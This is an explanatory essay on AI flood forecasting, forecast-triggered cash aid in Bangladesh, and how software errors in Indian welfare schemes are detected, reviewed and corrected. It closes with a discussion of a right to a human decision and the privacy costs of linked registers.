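Nearing, Cohen and Dube (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, describe a method that Google now uses to predict floods on rivers without gauges. They trained a single neural network on data from thousands of gauged rivers around the world. The network learned how weather, soil and slope relate to flow, and it can apply those relationships to a river that nobody has measured. To test it, they withheld some gauges during training and compared its predictions with the readings from those gauges.

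Nearing and colleagues report that the network's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, the same-day estimates of GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system. The network also predicted floods of a size that occurs once in five years about as accurately as existing systems predicted those that occur every year. Five days is enough time to move cattle and grain. Google publishes the forecasts for free, and by 2024 they covered more than 80 countries, including places that previously had no useful warning. That November, Google said a newer version was as accurate seven days ahead as the old one was at five.

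The forecasts are still less reliable where gauges are scarce. In the same evaluation, both Google's model and GloFAS did notably worse in Africa and South America than in Europe and North America, and the gap was wider for rarer floods. Google has said that its model brings forecasts in Africa and Asia up to the standard previously available in Europe. This can be true despite the remaining gap, because the model improved forecasts in Europe too. The comparison by continent doesn't give a separate result for South Asia, and a result for all of Asia combines rivers that behave very differently, such as the large rivers of Bangladesh and the short, steep ones of Japan.

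The researchers measured reliability with the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of warnings that a flood follows, and recall is the share of floods that a warning precedes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Imagine 100 districts, each with a one-in-five chance of a serious flood this year. About 20 will flood. If a model predicts floods in 20 districts and ten of them flood, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.5. Ten districts get a useful warning, ten get a false alarm and ten flood without warning. This is much better than having no warnings, but people may start to ignore them after a few false alarms.

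AI flood forecasting still needs river gauges. Nearing and colleagues recommend more river data as the best way to improve forecasts, since a model needs it for training and can also use today's readings to correct tomorrow's forecast. A gauge is also the most direct way to check whether a forecast was right. Even the test on withheld gauges covers only rivers that have had a gauge, and the model may do worse on small or remote rivers that never had one.

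### Paying people before the water arrives

A forecast can also release money. In 2020, United Nations agencies agreed on a plan for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, with the funds and the conditions for spending them settled in advance. The plan worked in stages:

1. If GloFAS showed a severe flood as more likely than not ten days ahead, the agencies would prepare.
2. If Bangladesh's own flood centre then forecast water well above the danger level within five days, they would act.
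3. The World Food Programme would send cash to poor households near the river through their mobile-money accounts.

Both forecasts reached their triggers that July. The World Food Programme paid roughly 23,000 households 4,500 taka (about $53) each before the flood peaked. The economist Ashley Pople and her colleagues later compared them with similar households that had received nothing, and found that the paid households were 36 percent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood and were still eating better three months later.

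The programme reached around 100,000 people, assuming about four per household, while that summer's floods affected more than five million across Bangladesh. The main reason for the gap was the programme's limited budget, which better data would not have changed. Within the chosen area, the agency also needed a name and a working mobile-money account for each household, and five days is very little time to open accounts for those without one. Even a family living beside the gauge could get nothing after a correct forecast. Registering households before the flood season would help, though families who move in afterwards would still be missing from the list.

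The more good early payments do, the less certain a forecast needs to be before an agency pays. Suppose 100 taka before a flood does as much good as 200 taka afterwards. Paying early is then cheaper if the chance of a flood is above 50 percent. But a payment after a false alarm still goes to a poor family. If it does half as much good as the same sum paid after a flood, the break-even chance falls to about 33 percent. A programme that evacuates people would need a different calculation, because people lose time and wages in a needless evacuation.

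Bangladesh's plan used conventional forecasts, and both of its triggers referred to a gauge at Bahadurabad on the Jamuna, so an agency could not copy it on a Nigerian river without a gauge. Google's model makes a similar trigger possible there, and satellite radar images could show afterwards how far the water had spread. But the agency would still need to know who lives beside the river. A population map that gives their village a weight of zero would leave them out of the plan before any forecast was made.

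## How wrong decisions are corrected, and which repairs have worked

A village that a population map misses gets no chance to object before the flood arrives. People who lose food, pensions or wages usually can object. How much a bad record harms them depends on who has to prove the error, whether the benefit continues in the meantime, whether the agency gives notice and a reason, and whether a correction reaches every database that holds the wrong entry. Five schemes compare as follows on the first three points:

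| Scheme | Who proves the error | Benefit meanwhile | Notice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana's food cards | The family | Stops | No notice of cancellation |
| Haryana's pensions | The pensioner files a request, then officials visit | Stops | Some never learned the reason |
| South Africa's monthly grant | The applicant, without new evidence on appeal | Stops for that month | A stated reason |
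| West Bengal's food rations | The deleted voter | Continues for those who have appealed or applied for citizenship | Notice of a voter-roll hearing |
| India's new rural employment scheme | An official investigates after a complaint | No guarantee in the complaint rules | Written conclusions |

The first point matters because the agency usually holds the evidence. Bismillah Bee needed a charity's help to trace the owner of the car on her husband's file, though the vehicle licensing office could have looked up the owner in minutes.

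The fourth point is harder to compare, because agencies rarely publish which lists receive a correction. If five offices have copied a false death record, and a pensioner has an independent 80 percent chance of persuading each one to fix it, the chance that all five will is only 33 percent. In Rajasthan, registering a death also updates the ration and voter lists, according to *India's states hold the data* (2026), an opinion article in Governance Now by Vivek Agarwal of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. But the same link can spread a false death record, and it was in Rajasthan that the government wrongly declared Sangri Devi dead. A linked system therefore needs to send corrections to every list that received the error.

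### Stopping first or paying first

Suppose a scheme has one million recipients, a program wrongly flags 1 percent of them, and each correction takes a year. If the agency stops payments before checking the flags, 10,000 people each lose 12 months of benefit, or 120,000 person-months in total. If it keeps paying until somebody has verified each flag, those people lose nothing, but the agency also keeps paying the people it flagged correctly. If there are 30,000 of them, a year's delay wastes 360,000 person-months of benefit. Finishing the checks in a month would cut the benefit wrongly withheld under the first policy to 10,000 person-months and the benefit wasted under the second to 30,000.

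Which policy is better depends on the share of flags that are wrong, q, and on how many times worse it is for an eligible person to lose a month's benefit than for an ineligible person to receive one, w. Paying first does less harm when

w × q > 1 − q

In the example, q is 25 percent, so paying first is better if w is above 3. Haryana restored 70 percent of the old-age allowances it had stopped. At that rate, paying first would have been better even if the government cared only half as much about a pensioner's loss as about its own.

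But paying ineligible people is costly, as India's PM-KISAN scheme shows. Since 2019 the scheme has paid landholding farmers 6,000 rupees (roughly $70) a year, excluding better-off groups such as income-tax payers. In July 2021 the government told parliament that it had paid 29.9 billion rupees to more than 4.2 million ineligible people. Even in West Bengal, which had joined only that May, the government had to recover money from 19 farmers, DT Next reported.

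States have recovered little of the money. The total recovered was 3.35 billion rupees by February 2024 (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, *Recovery of Funds Under PM-KISAN*, 2024) and 4.17 billion by December 2025 (Free Press Journal, 2025). The later figure is at most 14 percent of the 2021 total, because some of it may come from overpayments discovered after 2021.

These figures overstate what a short check would cost. The average ineligible recipient had collected about 7,100 rupees, more than a year's payments. If officials had caught them all after one instalment, the loss would have been 8.4 billion rupees instead of 29.9 billion.

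The overpayments have continued. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported in September that money was still going to the accounts of 13,903 dead farmers in Azamgarh, one district of Uttar Pradesh. At the full rate, that would cost 83 million rupees a year. Better death records would help there, but they would not have prevented the fraud that Hindustan Times' *PM-Kisan* (2026) describes. In that case, somebody allegedly used a local government office's login to enter bogus farmers directly. The alleged loss is more than 600 million rupees, enough to pay 100,000 farmers for a year.

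### What back payments can repair

PM-KISAN now stops payments to farmers who haven't completed an online identity check, linked their land records or set up payment through Aadhaar. When they finish, they also receive the instalments they missed, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Funds Scheme to PM-KISAN* (2025). The ministry's figures for 2024–25 make it possible to estimate how much of this money arrives late, because anything above 2,000 rupees per person is presumably arrears:

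| Instalment | Recipients | Total paid (rupees) | Average per person (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 93.8 million | 210.6 billion | 2,245 |
| 18th | 95.9 million | 206.7 billion | 2,154 |
| 19th | 100.7 million | 235.0 billion | 2,334 |

The excess comes to about 71 billion rupees in one year, or nearly 36 million missed instalments. That is more than twice the amount the government said in 2021 that it had paid to ineligible people. In the north-eastern state of Manipur, the average recipient of the 19th instalment got about 8,100 rupees, which implies three missed instalments.

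When arrears are paid, people who were wrongly denied a benefit receive it late instead of losing it. This works fairly well for a farm subsidy but badly for food, because grain that arrives months late can't feed a family during the months it went without. In the Jharkhand fingerprint experiment, households without a linked Aadhaar number became 10 percentage points less likely to receive any grain, according to Governance Now. The average value of the food they received fell by about 10 percent, so households that got nothing probably bore most of the loss.

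### Why a human check can fail

Agencies often promise that a person will review what the software flags, but election officers in West Bengal had only a few seconds for each notice they signed. More time would not be enough if officials risk trouble for disagreeing with the software. In Telangana, officials had to give reasons when they overruled the software but not when they agreed with it.

A review also adds nothing if the official sees only the program's flag. If 90 percent of flags are correct, for example, an official with no other information will be right most often by approving every one. To do better, the official needs information the program did not have, which could come from a visit, a phone call or the paper record.

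An agency could test whether officials catch the software's mistakes by having inspectors visit some flagged people first, then adding those cases to the officials' ordinary queue without the inspectors' findings. If officials overturn only ten of 100 flags that the inspectors found to be wrong, the review is missing most of the errors. The share of all flags that officials overturn isn't enough to judge the review. If they overturn 2 percent, the software may be very accurate, or the officials may be approving nearly everything.

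### India's rural employment scheme

On 1 July 2026 India replaced its rural jobs programme with VB-G RAM G, which guarantees 125 days of paid manual work a year to every rural household that asks for it. The law, published in India Code's *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), provides for AI in planning, audits and fraud prevention. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the AI is meant to identify possible irregularities without automatically approving or rejecting projects. Informatics' *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026) reports that the government also plans to use AI to help auditors pick high-risk offices.

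By late October the scheme had made 37.6 million payments, according to Prokerala's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). If software had flagged 1 percent of these payments and each had required a half-day field visit, about 2,300 officials would have had to work full-time since July to check them all. Ten could have checked them on a screen in the same period, at one minute each. Both approaches are compatible with the promise that humans will decide.

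The better repair worked in an early case. At a meeting with Rajasthan's government in August, the central rural development ministry learned of about 256,000 duplicated photographs in the state's attendance checks, 205,000 of them from Jaisalmer district. Five teams visited the villages and in most areas found neither workers nor work, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). Officials suspect somebody used a cloned version of the attendance app. The visits were feasible because most cases came from a few places. If the same number had been scattered across India's 231,000 participating village councils, there would have been about one per council, too many places to visit.

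The promise of a human decision may not cover face recognition, the AI that affects workers most directly because their wages depend on the attendance it records. PIB's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), an official guide, promises an exception for network failures and faulty devices. Nitnaware's *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* reports that in June, before the new scheme began, a coalition of rural workers' groups alleged that such checks were already excluding people. Jagran (2026) reports that the government launched an upgraded app in October to stop fake attendance. Stricter checks would make it more important that workers have a reliable way to get an exception.

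As written, the complaint rules are better than those of the older schemes. Workers can complain orally and must get a dated acknowledgement. An official has to investigate on site within seven working days and give the result in writing. A complaint that stays unresolved for 15 days automatically moves to the next level. There are three levels of appeal with 30 days each, so a worker who always appeals immediately should have a final answer within about 105 days. Officials can cancel a household's job card only if it is a duplicate, the whole household has moved away for good, or all its adults have died.

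But the incentives to resolve complaints properly are weak. An official can face a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees for missing a deadline, so one who is short of time could reject a complaint without a proper visit to avoid the penalty. Compensation for late wages is 0.05 percent a day, which is 90 paise (about one US cent) for each day's delay in paying for a six-day week at 300 rupees a day. The central government can also stop funds to a state's scheme while it investigates a complaint, which could leave honest workers waiting for their pay.

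Each district will have an ombudsperson, who must attend at least three public hearings a month, according to The New Indian Express' *Grievances under VB-G RAM G* (2026). With 108.8 million active workers and fewer than 800 districts in India, each ombudsperson will cover more than 130,000 workers on average. The government issued the guidelines only in November, so there are no results yet.

### A right to a human decision

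Chaudhary (2026), in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, argues that Indians need a legal right to a human decision. The article opens with Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who starved to death in Jharkhand in 2017 after her family lost its ration card because of a failed link. The constitutional argument relies on Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law and which courts read as forbidding arbitrary state action, and on Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty. It can be set out in four steps:

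1. Food and subsistence wages are part of the right to life.
2. The state may therefore take them away only by a fair procedure, with notice, reasons and a hearing.
3. A program can't consider an explanation that its form has no field for, and an official can't give reasons for a score he doesn't understand.
4. So a person with the power to change the outcome must make the decision.

The last step is the weak point. The first three support a right to notice, reasons and a hearing, but a human official can deny those too. An official enforcing the linking rule by hand would also have cancelled the Kumari family's card. Giving local officials discretion also lets them ask for bribes again, and preventing that was Telangana's best argument for using software.

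A narrower right would avoid much of this. Software could approve claims on its own, but only a person who had heard from the claimant could refuse one or stop a payment. Officials could then spend more of their time on the cases where a mistake does most harm. The wording would matter too. European law and Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 both restrict significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency could try to avoid such a restriction by having an official sign whatever the software produces.

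### Changing how people get on and off a list

Keeping applications open all year helps families whose circumstances change between surveys. PM-KISAN does this. Its number of recipients rose by 7 percent over the three instalments of 2024–25, but the increase includes farmers who had registered years earlier and only then completed their checks, so it doesn't measure the effect of open registration. Open applications also achieve little if nobody processes them. Telangana had about 2.4 million undecided food-card applications in July 2025. In Togo, registering required only a basic phone, yet fewer than half of rural adults tried.

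The evidence is stronger for field visits before removal, although none of the documented cases had a comparison group. In Jaisalmer, visits largely supported the suspicion of fraud. In Telangana, visits made years after the cancellations showed that at least 15,471 families were eligible. In Jharkhand, where most of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, visits beforehand could have prevented many of the cancellations. Visits work best for facts an inspector can see, such as whether a pensioner is alive, and are less useful for checking last month's income.

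The same distinction helps to explain the mixed results of community checks. When residents in Bangladesh ranked their neighbours, they missed most of the households with the lowest consumption, though people found the method fairer than phone data. In Kenya, chiefs and politicians used local selection to reward supporters. But in Uganda, local officials only had to find older people with missing or incorrect IDs, and they found at least 50,000. Neighbours often know who is alive and roughly how old they are, but not what each household spends. The new employment law requires a public audit of all works at least every six months, in which villagers answer questions about things they can observe, such as whether a pond was dug.

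### Changing the rules, the data and the tests

Paying everyone in a category, such as households with young children, removes the need to estimate income. Brown and colleagues simulated such payments using survey data from several African countries and found that they reduced poverty about as much as a means test. The simulations did not test whether a government could find everyone in the category. Uganda's old-age grant is for everyone aged 80 and over, but it still excluded Okye because his card gave the wrong age.

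India's employment guarantee is even simpler, because any rural adult willing to do manual work for 300 to 450 rupees a day qualifies. Better-off people have little reason to apply, so the government doesn't need to know anyone's income. It still needs accurate records, though, because workers' attendance can be faked, as happened in Jaisalmer, even when nobody has to claim to be poor.

Common data standards have the least evidence so far. Indian states have agreed a roadmap with the national statistics ministry under which they are supposed to set up bodies to govern their data and name a custodian for important datasets by the end of December 2026. Agarwal wants these bodies to have legal powers and wants a named official to answer for the errors in each dataset. He cites an estimate by NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, that poor data raises welfare spending by 4 to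 7 percent a year. The estimate doesn't show how much of this increase standards would prevent. It also counts only excess spending, so it misses wrongful exclusions, which make spending look lower.

Standards can make it easier to match two departments' spellings of a name or formats for a date, but they can't add a birth that nobody registered. A custodian might help more, because a pensioner would at least know which official had to correct her record.

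Testing software on local records before launch costs little, and there is good evidence that local data matters. Flipkart's geocoder, trained on Indian deliveries, was far more precise on Indian addresses than Google's. Yet in West Bengal, the Election Commission did not test how well its software converted old voter rolls. Somebody also has to act on the results of testing. Kenya's government launched its health-premium formula days after its consultants had warned against it.

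A small sample can show roughly how often the software flags people wrongly. If inspectors visit 300 randomly chosen people whom it has flagged and find no mistakes, the true share of wrong flags is probably below 1 percent. If they find 30 mistakes, the share is probably between 7 and 14 percent, and the agency should not stop anybody's benefit without a visit.

### Better registers and wider surveillance

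More complete, accurate and better-linked registers also make government surveillance easier and more effective. Samagra Vedika began as a police tool for profiling people of interest before Telangana used it to screen families for food aid. West Bengal has used a voter roll to remove people from welfare lists. Both states reused records that people had supplied for another purpose.

Agarwal accepts part of this objection and opposes a single database of everything a state knows about its citizens. He favours a federated design, in which each department keeps its own data and shares it only for a specific purpose set by law. PM-KISAN's check for income-tax payers could work this way, because the farm office needs only a yes or no, not anyone's tax return.

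A federated design reduces the risk of profiling but doesn't remove it. Ten yes-or-no questions can sort people into 1,024 groups, so an official who can ask enough of them can still build a profile. Recording every query and letting people see who has looked them up would discourage this, and would also help them trace a wrong refusal. India's 2025 data-protection rules allow the government to process personal data to deliver benefits, but the standards it must meet take effect only in May 2027, months after the states are due to have their new data bodies.

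Several repairs require little or no extra data about the people on an agency's list, such as paying them while it checks their cases, paying arrears or accepting applications all year. Others conflict directly with privacy. India's employment law requires officials to publish attendance details every day so that villagers can spot workers who don't exist, but this also lets anyone see where a real worker spent the day.
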